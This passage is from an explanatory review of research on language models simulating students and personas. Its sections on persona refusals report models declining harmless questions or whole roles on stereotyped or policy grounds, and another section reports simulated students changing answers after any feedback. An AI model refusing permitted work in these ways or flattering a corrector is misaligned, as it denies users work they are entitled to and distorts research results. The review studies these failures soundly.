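The average was then almost exactly right. The researchers say that this method fails to reproduce the pupils' score distribution, but its JSD was 0.102 for Llama and 0.093 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, nearly as good as with single-pass reading. (It also shows that the high JSDs in the first table came mainly from the high averages. The role prompt describes the same typical pupil every time, but random errors fixed most of the mismatch without making the pupils any more varied.)

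When Balog and Bakken ranked the questions by difficulty, the correlation between the real and simulated rankings was only 0.065 for Llama and 0.090 for Gemini, compared with about 0.30 for both models with single-pass reading. They also sorted the questions into six bands of difficulty and averaged the gap between real and simulated success rates. With random errors, the average gap was 13 points, even though the overall success rates agreed. They call this measure expected calibration error, but it compares two success rates and does not measure confidence. A test designer who relied on this simulated class would conclude that the easy and hard questions were about equally difficult.

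If a simulated class's errors fell at random, low confidence would not be a sign of a wrong answer, even if the class matched real children's confidence on every question.

A teacher who wants to see typical misconceptions needs simulated pupils to choose the same wrong answers as real pupils, not just miss the same questions. Acquaye and colleagues found that the most popular wrong answer among simulated pupils was also the most popular among real ones on about 31% to 47% of questions, depending on the model. They put chance at 25% for questions with four options, but only three of those options are wrong, so picking a wrong answer at random would match a third of the time. The weakest models may therefore have done no better than chance. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* cites a 2025 study in which adjusting the randomness of models' answers made the overall distribution more human-like,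 but did not reliably reproduce which questions people found hard or which wrong answers they chose.

### Training on real students' mistakes

The alternative to prompting is to train a model on what particular students did. In *StudentSim*, researchers from Microsoft and the University of Illinois simulated 30 chess players, 15 learners of English and 15 mathematics students. They first trained a small open model with 4 billion parameters on records from many people, so that it learned common mistakes. They then trained a separate copy on the records of each of the 60 people and tested whether it could predict that person's later responses.

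In chess, the simulators predicted 51.5% of the players' moves, compared with 23.2% for GPT-5.4 when it received a description of each player's past games. The simulators' prompts, unlike GPT-5.4's, also listed likely moves from Maia2, a program trained on human games, so the comparison isn't quite fair. Maia2 alone predicted 45.4%, so the training probably added closer to 6 percentage points than 28. First training on many players helped. When the researchers replaced those players' records with repeated copies of one player's games, accuracy on a three-player test fell from 51.3% to 46.0%.

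The mathematics result is harder to interpret. For each problem, the simulator had to pick the student's actual answer from a list that also included three common answers from other students. It picked the student's answer 63.8% of the time, against 61.2% for GPT-5.4. But the students had answered 70.6% of these problems correctly, so a program that always chose the correct answer to the problem would have beaten both. A better test would score the simulators separately on the 29.4% of problems that the students got wrong.

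The researchers also tested how the simulators responded to teaching. They showed each one a student's wrong answer and a tutor's explanation, then measured how often it answered correctly. The trained mathematics simulators did so 91.8% of the time, and GPT-5.4 71.0%. A simulator scores higher if it learns from the explanation, whether or not the real student would have. A simulated pupil who understood everything at the first attempt would therefore score 100%, but Yuan and colleagues warn that such a pupil would mislead a trainee teacher.

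## Simulated pupils in conversation with teachers

A fixed test shows which questions a simulated pupil gets wrong, but a teacher can also ask how the pupil got an answer, set a similar problem or offer a hint. Each of these gives the model another chance to use knowledge that the pupil shouldn't have. In November 2026, Xu and colleagues at Columbia University and Educational Testing Service published a study of 130 conversations between human teachers and simulated pupils, containing 3,339 pupil replies.

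The conversations came from three lessons. In each lesson, the model received a profile listing what the pupil knew and misunderstood, and how the pupil reasoned. Cecilia, in first grade, adds by drawing circles and counting on from whichever number comes first, and doesn't know that 6 + 2 equals 2 + 6. Caleb, in fifth grade, correctly identifies a mystery powder as baking soda but doesn't see that he could have done so without testing all five of its properties, a misconception that a test scoring only answers would miss.

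### Raphael's subtraction

Raphael, in third grade, doesn't understand borrowing. In each column he takes the smaller digit from the larger, whichever number it belongs to, so his answer to abc − def has the digits |a − d|, |b − e| and |c − f|. This is how he works out 325 − 74:

- ones: 5 − 4 = 1
- tens: 7 − 2 = 5
- hundreds: 3 − 0 = 3

The simulated pupil gets 351 instead of 251. Real pupils often make this mistake. *Interleaved Learning in Elementary School Mathematics* cites a study in which it accounted for 30% of calculation errors in three-digit subtraction.

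One teacher asked how many apples would be left after taking 30 from 325. Raphael, the simulated pupil, said 295, which is correct but breaks his profile because his column method gives 315. Some correct answers do fit the profile. Raphael has memorised subtraction facts up to 20, so he should say that 18 − 9 is 9, although his column method would give 11. The model has to work out which method he would use for each problem. It also has to keep him from learning, because the lesson trains teachers to draw out a pupil's thinking rather than correct it. If a teacher gives him directions, he follows them for the moment and returns to his own method on the next problem.

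### Two kinds of competence leakage

The 295 apples are an example of knowledge leakage, in which the pupil uses facts or methods beyond the profile. Xu and colleagues distinguish this from metacognition leakage, in which the pupil notices an error or learns something when, under the profile, they should not. For example, when a teacher offered Raphael a hint, he replied that he had probably gone wrong by always taking the smaller digit from the larger. Under his profile, he believes this method is right, so he should have declined the hint.

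Metacognition leakage matters for calibration because someone who notices their own errors can be less confident in them. Rinne and Mazzocco (2014), in *Knowing Right From Wrong In Mental Arithmetic Judgments*, relied on this connection when they used calibration to measure how well real children monitored their own thinking. Every year from fifth to eighth grade, the children judged whether sums such as 25 + 50 = 75 were correct and rated their confidence.

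Suppose Raphael solves ten problems, five of which require borrowing. He gets those five wrong and is 90% sure of all ten answers. He is overconfident by 40 points, and his AUROC is 0.5, so his confidence doesn't help to identify the errors. Now suppose the model playing him gives the same answers but lowers its confidence in the five wrong ones to 20%. Its overconfidence falls to 5 points and its AUROC rises to 1. The calibration is much better, but the simulation is less accurate because Raphael doesn't know which of his answers are wrong.

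Real children can be very overconfident about spotting mistakes. In *The Relationship Between Confidence and Conformity in a Non-routine Counting Task*, children from kindergarten to second grade judged how well they had detected errors in counting. Their average confidence exceeded their performance by 37 to 52 points, depending on the grade, and did not fall steadily with age. Xu and colleagues didn't ask the simulated pupils for confidence ratings, so we can't compare the pupils' confidence with the children's.

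### How common the violations were

| Lesson | Pupil replies | Violations of the profile | Knowledge leakage, share of violations | Metacognition leakage, share of violations |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Adding (Cecilia) | 958 | 181 | 36.5% | 7.7% |
| Subtraction (Raphael) | 1,768 | 251 | 66.9% | 12.4% |
| Mystery substance (Caleb) | 613 | 56 | 55.4% | 10.7% |

These percentages are shares of violations, not of all replies. In the subtraction lesson, 66.9% of violations is about 168 replies, or 9.5% of Raphael's replies. That figure probably overstates the usual rate, because the researchers included only transcripts in which human annotators had found at least one violation.

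ETS reports a lower violation rate for a lesson on fractions, in which 28 educators each talked to a simulated third-grader called Neil. Across the transcripts, 93.3% of his replies fitted his profile. The lessons aren't strictly comparable, since the educators were trying to teach Neil and he was allowed to learn. But even a low rate per reply can affect many conversations. If each reply had an independent 6.7% chance of breaking the profile, a conversation with 20 replies would have a 75% chance of containing at least one violation.

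Xu and colleagues conclude that most violations show too much competence. This is true of the subtraction and science lessons, which used GPT-5.3-chat, but in the adding lesson, which used the older GPT-4o, the two kinds of leakage together account for at most 44.2% of violations. The rest include cases where the pupil failed at something it could do according to its profile. The researchers also warn against concluding that metacognition leakage is easier for models to avoid, because they didn't control how often teachers asked questions that could reveal it.

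### From single questions to conversations

To find out whether conversation makes leakage more likely, Xu and colleagues took questions that had caused it in the subtraction and science lessons and asked them again under four conditions, giving the model the pupil's profile each time. The table shows how often GPT-5.3-chat broke the profile again, in the same way or a different one.

| What came before the question | Subtraction | Mystery substance |
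|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 61.7% | 21.6% |
| The original conversation, copied into the system prompt | 90.0% | 47.1% |
| The original conversation, as alternating turns | 88.3% | 37.3% |
| A new version of the conversation, with the model's own replies | 70.0% | 33.3% |

In four of the five model configurations, violations were least common when the question was asked on its own. The researchers suggest that in a conversation, keeping the misconception competes with responding to the teacher. The old transcripts may also contribute, since the subtraction conversations contained about five violations each and a model given one may continue in the same way. This would help explain why GPT-5.3-chat did better when it wrote the earlier replies itself.

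The size of the increase is less certain than its direction. The researchers chose questions that GPT-5.3-chat had already failed on during a conversation, which makes a high failure rate in conversation more likely. The samples may also have been small, since the percentages are consistent with as few as 20 questions in one lesson and 17 in the other, each asked three times.

More capable models generally broke the profile less often. Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from none to high helped slightly on single questions but hurt in all three conversational conditions. The comparison between models favors GPT-5.5 over GPT-5.3-chat because the questions were ones that GPT-5.3-chat had failed. The AI judges' labels are also imperfect. When the researchers checked about 200 replies on which at least three of the four judges agreed, they agreed with the majority 81% of the time.

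### Correct answers after any feedback

Raphael should keep his misconception whatever the teacher says, but many simulated pupils need to learn from good teaching. Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, tested whether they learn for the right reason. They gave seven open models a mathematics problem and a wrong answer, and told each model to respond as a student who believed the answer was correct. A teacher then gave one of three kinds of feedback:

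- Targeted feedback addressed the misconception behind the wrong answer.
- Misaligned feedback addressed a different misconception about the same topic.
- Generic feedback said only that the answer was wrong and asked the student to try again.

The researchers measured how often the model changed to the correct answer after each kind (F_T, F_M and F_G) and combined the results in a selective flip score:

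SFS = F_T − ½(F_M + F_G)

The score is 1 for a student who always corrects the answer after targeted feedback and never otherwise, and 0 for one who is equally likely to correct it after any feedback. The table shows four models' results on arithmetic problems.

| Model | Corrected after targeted feedback | After misaligned feedback | After generic feedback | SFS |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73% | 68% | 59% | 0.09 |
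| Llama 3.3 70B | 91% | 89% | 73% | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-4B | 94% | 93% | 92% | 0.01 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96% | 94% | 93% | 0.02 |

Scores were just as low on a set of multiple-choice questions. When Do and colleagues told the models to think about whether the feedback matched how they had approached the problem, no score rose above 0.14.

One problem asked for the solution to |x + 1| = −14, which has no solution, and the student's answer was 13. The misaligned feedback warned against splitting |x + 1| into separate parts. The model replied that it had forgotten that an absolute value can't be negative, though the teacher hadn't mentioned this. Do and colleagues conclude that the models treat any correction as a cue to solve the problem again with their own knowledge.

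A real child might also back down when a teacher says an answer is wrong, but a child who doesn't understand borrowing is unlikely to find the correct answer just from hearing "try again". Some pupils would find it if their mistake was only a slip, but the researchers had no data on how many, so we don't know what score a realistic class would get.

The prompt also didn't specify which misconception had caused the wrong answer, so the model might have lacked the information to identify the relevant feedback. A follow-up experiment by Do and colleagues partly answers this objection. They first asked the models to explain their wrong answers. The stronger models often gave explanations that fitted the intended misconception, but still abandoned it after the feedback.

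Models that corrected themselves more often after generic feedback scored lower. Do and colleagues take this as evidence that better problem-solvers make less faithful students, but the relationship is partly built into the score, which subtracts the rate of these corrections. The result still seems to conflict with Xu and colleagues' finding that more capable models break their profiles less often. The prompts may explain the difference. Raphael's profile spells out his wrong method, which a capable model can follow like any other instruction. A model given only a wrong answer has no such method to follow, and a capable one can easily solve the problem.

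The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B on sample replies in which the student changed the answer only after targeted feedback. Qwen3-4B's score rose by 0.555 on the arithmetic problems and 0.250 on the multiple-choice ones, and Llama's rose by 0.447 and 0.090, respectively. GPT-4o-mini wrote the sample replies, so the models learned the researchers' idea of a good simulated student, which may differ from how real students respond.

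### Whether a model can "unknow" something

The competence paradox of Yuan and colleagues may explain these failures. On their account, a model playing Raphael tends to start from the correct method and alter it, so it makes isolated mistakes instead of following a consistent wrong method.

They recommend that developers specify what a simulated student knows, what causes the student's errors and how both change with teaching. They propose five levels of specification. At E0, the developer specifies none of this, as in a prompt that just asks for a typical fifth-grader. At E3, a stable misconception determines the student's errors, and at E4, data from real learners determine both the student's knowledge and how it changes. Raphael's profile describes an E3 student, but his 295 apples show that describing a misconception doesn't guarantee that the model will apply it.

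The argument's weak point is the step from having knowledge to using it. A teacher who understands borrowing can easily work out what Raphael would answer, and Yuan and colleagues themselves note that human experts can feign ignorance. A model that can't forget how to borrow is always at risk of leaking that knowledge, but it might still apply Raphael's rule every time.

Researchers have also tried to remove a model's knowledge. In *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models*, Song, Guo and Lin (2026) trained a small model to favour plausible wrong answers to Python programming questions. Its accuracy fell from about 85% to below 50% as they trained it on more questions, and retraining it on the correct answers restored part of the lost accuracy. This makes the model a weaker student without giving it a particular misconception. It is also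 unclear whether the model lost the knowledge or learned not to use it.

*Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model taught a specific misconception also makes the error on problems where the misconception doesn't apply, and gets worse at solving them. A model trained on Raphael's mistakes might start to answer 11 for 18 − 9.

*HACHIMI-II* uses the model's knowledge to predict the pupil's error, on the grounds that a model has to know the right solution to judge where a pupil will depart from it. In one real tutoring session, a pupil expanded 3(n − 4) as 3n − 4. Four role-play simulators gave the correct 3n − 12, while the HACHIMI-II system predicted the pupil's mistake and then made it. Across two sets of tutoring sessions, the role-play simulators made an error in 7% to 18% of the turns where the real pupil had made one, while the HACHIMI-II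 system did so in 52% of these turns in one set and 76% in the other.

Most of this improvement disappeared without the step that predicts how the pupil will handle each turn, even when the third-person description of the pupil was kept. The full system also makes many errors that the pupils didn't. It reproduced 31.5% and 56.5% of the real errors in the two sets, counting an error as a match if it had the same type, location and cause. Judging from its combined scores, only about 37% and 25% of its own errors matched a real one.

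*Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter test on one of the same sets, counting only replies that made the same error as the real pupil. Four prompting methods reproduced between 0.9% and 3.2% of the errors, and the best fine-tuned model reproduced 8.2%. In both studies, the simulator predicted each reply from the real conversation up to that point, so neither tested whether a simulated pupil would keep the same misconception in a conversation that included its own earlier replies.

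## Refusing because the role supposedly cannot answer

Simulated pupils such as Raphael usually fail by knowing too much, but a model can also fail by declining a question that its character could have answered. A refusal fits the role when the character wouldn't know the answer, as when a simulated four-year-old says it has never heard of carbon dioxide. Other refusals reflect a stereotype that a certain kind of person is incapable, as when a model playing a physically disabled adult says it can't do algebra. A safety rule may also stop the model from playing the role at all, in which case the refusal comes from the assistant rather than the character.

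The wording of a refusal doesn't always show why the model refused. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, gave 162 roles to seven models. Some refusals said that the model couldn't do the task, some said that an AI couldn't be the person described, and some said only "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with this request", which fits any explanation.

### Roles that supposedly can't do mathematics

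Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Runs Deep*, were the first to show on a large scale that a model can treat a role as incapable. They used 19 roles defined by disability, religion, race, gender or politics, and about 4,200 questions from 24 datasets. Twenty-two of the datasets were MMLU subjects such as college physics, law and world history, and the other two covered sports and Python programming. The main model was the June 2023 version of ChatGPT-3.5. The model answered every question nine times in each role, three times with each of three role prompts. The baseline was the role "Human", which scored about the same as no role.

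Being disabled or religious doesn't imply knowing less physics, so these aren't low-expertise roles. When the researchers asked ChatGPT-3.5 directly who is better at mathematics, it replied that physical disability makes no difference. But when it played a physically disabled person, it cited the disability as a reason for not answering a mathematics question that it solved as an able-bodied person. Across all 24 datasets, its accuracy was 33% lower on average in the disabled role than in the able-bodied one, and the difference was significant on 23 of them.

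The excuses often had little to do with the question. The physically disabled character said it couldn't read anything related to the sociologist Durkheim. A religious character deferred to divine wisdom on a question about the vaporisation of water, and an atheist declined one about absolute poverty because it didn't believe in a poverty line set by a divine authority. These replies look more like associations with a word in the role prompt than estimates of what such people know. Gemini 2.5 Flash's refusals when playing an expert in the wrong field may have a similar cause.

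One of the three role prompts included the instruction to "closely mirror the knowledge and abilities of this persona", which encourages the model to look for the persona's limits. That could explain why the model declined some questions, but it doesn't justify giving the disabled character less knowledge than the able-bodied one.

### What remains without the refusals

A program extracted the answer from each reply, and a reply with no usable answer counted as an error. Gupta and colleagues noticed the abstentions when they read the replies, and then calculated what share of each role's errors were abstentions. The share was 58% for the physically disabled person, 49% for the religious person and 35% for the atheist, but under 11% for roles defined by politics, race or gender. The researchers don't state the rule they used to separate abstentions from other errors.

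The share of errors that are abstentions doesn't measure how much of the accuracy loss they caused. Suppose the "Human" role gets 60 of 100 questions right. The physically disabled role scores about 35% lower, so it gets 39 right and 61 wrong, and about 35 of those errors are abstentions. If the "Human" role would have answered 60% of those 35 questions correctly, the abstentions account for 21 lost right answers, which is the entire loss. If the model mostly declined questions that it would have got wrong anyway, they account for less of it.

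To test whether the roles also made the model reason worse, the researchers compared pairs of roles only on questions both had answered. The gap between the able-bodied and disabled roles shrank but did not disappear. They plot the remaining gaps for each dataset but don't give an overall figure. They highlight college mathematics, where the model scored 39% lower as a Donald Trump supporter than as a Barack Obama supporter.

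That example is weak evidence because it used one role prompt, one run and only 99 mathematics questions. In the results averaged over nine runs, college mathematics isn't among the five subjects with the largest gaps for this pair, the smallest of which was 17%. Much of the 39% may therefore come from the choice of prompt or from chance. The comparison supports the claim that some loss remains after the refusals are removed, but it doesn't establish how much.

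The problem also varied between models. Using one prompt and one run, Gupta and colleagues found significant losses in all 12 roles they tested on the November 2023 version of ChatGPT-3.5, in 10 of 12 on Llama 2 70B and in 5 of 12 on GPT-4 Turbo. The disability gap was also much smaller on GPT-4 Turbo. These models are now old, so the figures are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it happens today.

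### Telling the model not to refuse

Gupta and colleagues then tried to remove the bias by adding instructions to the role prompt. They tested two pairs of roles on four subjects each. The table averages their results over the four subjects. Where they tried two wordings of an instruction, it shows a result for each.

| Added instruction | Disabled role's loss compared with able-bodied | Religious role's loss compared with atheist |
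|---|---:|---:|
| None | 44% | 53% |
| Don't refuse to answer | 48%, 26% | 51%, 46% |
| Make an effort, but stay within the role | 39%, 51% | 83%, 71% |
| Don't rely on stereotypes | 35%, 33% | 40%, 44% |
| Treat the role as being as able as any human | 25%, 25% | 54%, 59% |
| Give both roles a profession that fits the subject | 6% | 1% |

The researchers conclude that general instructions had little or no effect. This conclusion is fair for the religious role, but some wordings cut the disabled role's average loss by over 40%. Telling the model to make an effort within the role made the religious character's loss much worse, presumably because it drew attention to the role's supposed limits.

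Only naming a profession nearly closed both gaps. A "physically-disabled historian" did almost as well on world history as an able-bodied one. This suggests that the model treats the role prompt as a complete description of the character's abilities, since a profession gives the character a reason to know the answer. Adding a second disadvantage could also raise scores. A character who was both physically disabled and religious scored higher than a character with either attribute alone, which is hard to explain if the model has a stable picture of what such people can do.

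Adding a profession to the role isn't a general remedy. The developer has to know the subject in advance, and making a layperson a physicist would defeat the purpose of a low-expertise role.

### The role, the task and the model

Safety training can also make a model refuse harmless requests, which researchers call false refusal. Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *No for Some, Yes for Others*, measured how much of it comes from the role. They tested 16 open models with 15 roles based on gender, race, religion and disability. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, how polite a text is and how offensive it is. Each model received about 127,000 requests across nine wordings of the prompt.

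On average, the models refused 1.4% of the logic requests, 5.6% of the politeness requests and 14.7% of the offensiveness requests. Refusal rates differed far more between models than between types of request. Llama 2 13B refused 87.4% of the offensiveness requests, while Qwen2.5-32B refused none. Newer Llama and Qwen models refused less than older ones, but Gemma 2 refused more than the first Gemma.

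To rank the causes, the researchers measured how far the refusal rate moves, on average, when one factor is fixed:

importance = average of | P(refusal | factor = x) − P(refusal) |

The choice of model mattered most, followed by the task, the role and the wording. They also fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of refusal while the others stay the same:

ln[p / (1 − p)] = constant + model + task + role + wording

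Here p is the probability of a refusal. Raising e to the power of a coefficient gives the number that multiplies the odds of a refusal, as in these examples calculated from the published coefficients.

| Change | Odds of refusal |
|---|---:|
| Offensiveness task instead of logic | 64 times higher |
| Politeness task instead of logic | 8 times higher |
| Black person instead of atheist | 14 times higher |
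| White person instead of atheist | 9 times higher |
| Physically disabled person instead of atheist | 2 times higher |
| Llama 3 8B instead of Llama 2 13B | 36 times lower |
| Adding "Only answer with the label" | 4 times lower |

The role therefore has less influence than the model or the task, but its effect can still be large. Its importance also varies between models, which the overall ranking doesn't show. Llama 2 13B refused about 75% of the offensiveness requests without any role, and adding roles raised that by 12 points. Qwen1.5-32B refused none without a role and 17.3% with one, so the roles account for all of its refusals. In the preprint's abstract, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues suggest that earlier work overestimated the effects of roles, but they left this suggestion out of the published abstract.

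The high rate for white people makes it hard to explain the results by prejudice against disadvantaged groups alone. The models may be reacting to any mention of race next to offensive text. The prompts were also questions, such as whether a Black person would classify a text as offensive, rather than role assignments in the usual sense, and refusing to speak for a whole group might be a reasonable response.

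Some of the recorded refusals may also have been answers. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if it began with one of a list of phrases, including "I cannot", "sorry" and "no" followed by a comma or full stop. By this method, "No, a Black person would not find this offensive" counts as a refusal, although it answers the question. The odds of refusal were about five times lower when the prompt began "A Black person would label this text as" than with one of the yes-or-no wordings, as one would expect if some answers were miscounted.

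The same method would also miss many refusals of the kind Gupta and colleagues found. All 12 sample abstentions in their tables begin with "As a" or "As an", followed by the role, and none of those openings is on the list. The two studies therefore count largely different behaviour, so a low rate in one is weak evidence of a low rate in the other.

### Refusing the role itself

Some models refuse certain roles even when the task requires no particular knowledge. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, described 1,144 invented people by 26 attributes each and asked eight models to introduce themselves as these people. HER-32B, a model trained specifically for role-play, sometimes refused to introduce itself as a person with an intellectual disability, citing policies against "dehumanizing or stereotypical depictions of vulnerable groups". The researchers report this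 for one model and don't say how often it happened.

The refusal can't be an imitation of the character's limits, because the character only had to say who they were. It also blocks a role for which lower scores on some tests might be realistic, whereas a physical disability has no bearing on knowledge of physics. An experimenter who recorded these refusals as "doesn't know" would be attributing a company's policy to the simulated person.

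HER-32B also refused to play an accountant with no education, high neuroticism and low agreeableness, on the grounds that the profile contradicted itself. Xiao and colleagues regard this as a stereotype, since neurotic and disagreeable accountants exist. They are right about the temperament, but it is more reasonable to see a contradiction in an accountant with no education.

These refusals can depend on small changes in wording. In tests by Luz de Araujo and Roth, one Gemma model refused 28.7% of requests when playing a "black person" and 3.0% when playing an "african-american person". On questionnaires about attitudes, GPT-4 refused 97.9% of the time as the Austrian politician Jörg Haider and 22.8% as the socialist Rosa Luxemburg, although the reason it gave, that it couldn't respond as a real person, applied to both. To see how much refusal varies with wording alone, the researchers also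 tested 30 ways of saying "helpful assistant". They consider some of the differences desirable. Among the political figures, the models refused most often on average when asked to play Adolf Hitler, and a model that declines to speak as Hitler may be doing what its developers want.

A model can also break character because it has been told to be an assistant. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) counts refusals together with replies in which the model answers as an AI. It reports rates of at most 2.4% in three open models, but notable difficulties with some groups in Gemma 3 27B, and suggests a conflict with the system prompt as the cause.

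Getting a model to accept the role doesn't remove the stereotype. Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher (2026), in *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles*, had three models write social media posts as people with disabilities and compared them with Reddit posts by disabled people. The models' posts were often unrealistically positive and left out many of the difficulties the real writers described. The models also associated careers and entertainment more with personas whose prompts didn't mention a disability.

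### When declining is good role-play

Whether a refusal is good role-play depends on the character and the question. *LETGAMES* (2026) tests memory games on simulated patients with cognitive impairment, and its prompt limits a moderately impaired patient to remembering one or two items out of three to five. For this patient, "I don't quite remember" is a good answer. The same reply would be suspicious from a character whose only stated difference is a physical disability, if an able-bodied character remembered everything.

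Whether a refusal suggests bias depends mostly on how often the model declines the same questions in other roles. Most adults can't answer college physics questions, so a model playing a physically disabled adult can realistically decline one, but it should decline just as often when playing an able-bodied adult. The stated reason can also help reveal bias, since "I never studied physics" is plausible for either character, while "I'm disabled, so I can't calculate" is a stereotype. But the same stereotype may also affect a model that declines without giving a reason or answers badly instead of declining.

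An abstention rate does not show which questions a model declined. For example, a simulated child and a simulated disabled adult could each decline 30 of 100 questions, even if the child declined the 30 that real children find hardest and the adult declined every question containing a number.

For fictional characters, researchers can mark in advance which questions the character should decline. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Staying In Character*, did this with 4,386 questions about eight novels. The character could know the answer to 2,442 of them and should have declined the other 1,944. The researchers combined accuracy on the two sets in a score that is high only if both are high:

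score = (n_K + n_U) / (n_K / A_K + n_U / A_U)

Here n_K and n_U are the numbers of knowable and unknowable questions, A_K is the share of knowable questions answered correctly, and A_U is the share of unknowable questions declined. One reduced version of their system declined 93.1% of the unknowable questions but answered only 10.8% of the knowable ones correctly, for a score of 17.8%. The full system declined 81.2% of the unknowable questions, answered 68.1% of the knowable ones correctly, and scored 73.3%. The reduced version would look better if judged only by its refusals. A scoring guide in *MOA* (2025) likewise gives no credit for answering questions beyond the character's knowledge or for refusing questions within it.

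This line is harder to draw for a toddler or a layperson. No novel records what they know, so an experimenter would again need answers from real people.

It also helps to ask the model what it thinks the character would know. In *CHARM*, Han, Park and colleagues (2026) ask in one conversation whether a character would know of something, and in another ask the character a factual question about it. If the model says the character would know of it but declines the factual question, they call this an "incidental refusal", because the model didn't decline due to a limit it had recognised. ChatGPT-3.5's refusals when playing a physically disabled person are similar, since it had denied that the disability affected mathematical ability.

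## Roles with a known limit: dead figures, past dates and unheard speech

Some roles have a limit that anyone can check. Marilyn Monroe died in 1962, so she can't have known who became the 41st US president in 1989. Someone who doesn't speak Spanish can't report what two Spanish speakers said. A researcher can therefore mark each abstention in these roles as right or wrong without testing real people. This is harder for a simulated layperson, because nobody has a full list of what a typical layperson knows.

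The characters in these roles can be experts, such as a dead physicist, but the model still has to answer without using something it knows, as it does when it plays a layperson. This should be easier than playing a layperson, because the limit is a date or a plain statement and the model doesn't have to guess what ordinary people learn.

### Dead characters and later presidents

Bai, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Incongruence*, told four models to play 100 historical figures who died between 1890 and 1993. They asked each character to name a US president by number, and to say who was president in a given year, from 30 years before the character's death to 30 years after it. Without a role, the models answered every question correctly. A faithful character would answer questions about the time up to its death and decline any about later years.

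| Model | Abstention rate after death | Conditional accuracy in the role |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.7% | 92% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 9.6% | just under 100% |
| Gemma 2 9B | under 3% | 92% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | under 3% | about 92% |

Llama often gave an answer even when it abstained. It answered 93.8% of questions about events after the figure's death and abstained on 18.7%. These rates add up to 112.5%, so at least two-thirds of its abstentions must also have contained an answer, though Bai and colleagues put the share at 60%. Asked about the 46th president, a simulated Marie Curie said she didn't know, then added, "Let me ask my husband. Oh, he told me it's Joe Biden."

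The prompt may explain some of the low abstention rates. It required the model to output only the answer, which discourages declining, and it didn't specify that the character's knowledge should end at death. The researchers accept that some users may want a historical figure who can discuss the present, and Gemma and GPT-4.1-nano behaved roughly as if that were the task.

A stricter prompt gave the year of death and told the model to decline any question about a later event. Llama's abstention rate on questions about events after the death rose by 75.5 percentage points, to about 94%, and Gemma's rose by 66.1 points. Llama also mostly stopped giving replies that both declined and answered the question. So these small models could keep to the limit much better than their results with the first prompt suggested.

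But the stricter prompt also lowered conditional accuracy, the accuracy of the remaining answers, by a further 6.5 points for Llama and 8.1 for Gemma, although both models had answered all the questions correctly without a role. Accuracy also fell when the models played six living public figures, who could have known every answer. Adding a character can lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to what the character knows, as with the names and favourite colours that Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested.

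### Probes of death and time

Llama and Claude abstained gradually more often around the year of their character's death, rather than switching abruptly from never abstaining to always abstaining. Bai and colleagues suspected that the models had no precise record of when the character died. To test this, they trained linear probes on the models' internal activity. In Llama, a probe classified characters as dead or alive almost perfectly when the model wasn't playing a role, but with only about 85% accuracy when it was. They then trained 30 more probes, one for each distance from the death year, to classify whether the character was alive in a given year. The probes did worse the closer the year was to the death, with or without a role.

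In the dead-or-alive comparison, the role prompt was "You are" followed by a name, while the prompt without a role was "Tell me something about" followed by the name. A request for biographical facts probably makes a person's death more prominent than a role does, so the wording may account for some of the difference.

The researchers also asked Llama directly whether the person was dead. Without a role, it always answered correctly, but in the role it did so only 88.9% of the time. Some of those errors may be reasonable role-play, since a character taking part in a conversation has good reason to say it's alive. The year of death is a fairer question, and Llama's accuracy on it fell from about 91% without the role to 84% in the role.

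Another linear probe estimated the year that a question referred to. Training chooses the probe's weights w to minimise

Σᵢ (yᵢ − aᵢ·w)² + λ‖w‖²

Here aᵢ is the model's activity for question i, yᵢ is the true year, and the second term keeps the weights small so that the probe doesn't fit noise. On questions about presidential terms, playing a role raised the probe's typical error from 2.6 to 10.8 years in Llama and from 2.2 to 5.4 years in Gemma, but the estimated years stayed almost in the right order. The researchers conclude that a role shifts the model's internal representation of dates, which causes the loss of accuracy.

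Their own follow-up, which asked the characters whether various artworks had come out in a given year, gives a reason for doubt. Llama's accuracy fell from 85.0% without a role to 38.6% with one, but the probe's error on artworks rose only from 7.3 to 7.7 years. That increase is probably too small to explain the drop in accuracy.

Llama's score is also below the 50% that random answers to yes-or-no questions would get, so something must have pushed it toward the wrong answer. A model playing a character who died in 1962 might say "no" when asked if a song came out in 1985, because the character died before the song existed. The scoring would count this as an error, even though the model was keeping to the limit of the character's knowledge.

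### Recognising a limit and breaking it

A model might name a later president because it doesn't recognise that the character couldn't know the answer, or it might recognise this and answer anyway. Han and colleagues separate these cases by comparing the two conversations in their test. They used 40 real and fictional characters from five cultural regions, and asked about modern inventions that a historical character couldn't know, or people and things from outside the character's world. Each factual question had five options, and the correct one was always to decline.

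| Model | Recognised the limit | Declined the factual question | Recognised the limit but answered |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 91.3% | 18.9% | 72.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.9% | 45.2% | 50.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 94.0% | 64.4% | 33.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.1% | 37.5% | 52.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 87.8% | 41.1% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.6% | 59.5% | 24.7% |

When any of the six models answered a question it should have declined, it had usually recognised the limit when asked about it directly. To test whether the models were using real knowledge, the researchers took the cases where a model had recognised that something lay outside the character's world but still picked the factually correct answer. They then asked for the same kind of fact with the model playing the person the question was about. In five of the six models, 78% to 100% of these cases passed this check, so the models very probably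 knew the fact and failed to withhold it.

This explanation fits GPT-4o less well than the others. It picked the factually correct answer in only 60 such cases, against 519 for GPT-5.5, although it broke recognised limits more often. If both models were asked the same questions, GPT-4o gave the correct answer in no more than about a sixth of its violations of this kind. In the rest, it chose a wrong answer over the option to decline, which looks more like a bias toward answering than leaked knowledge.

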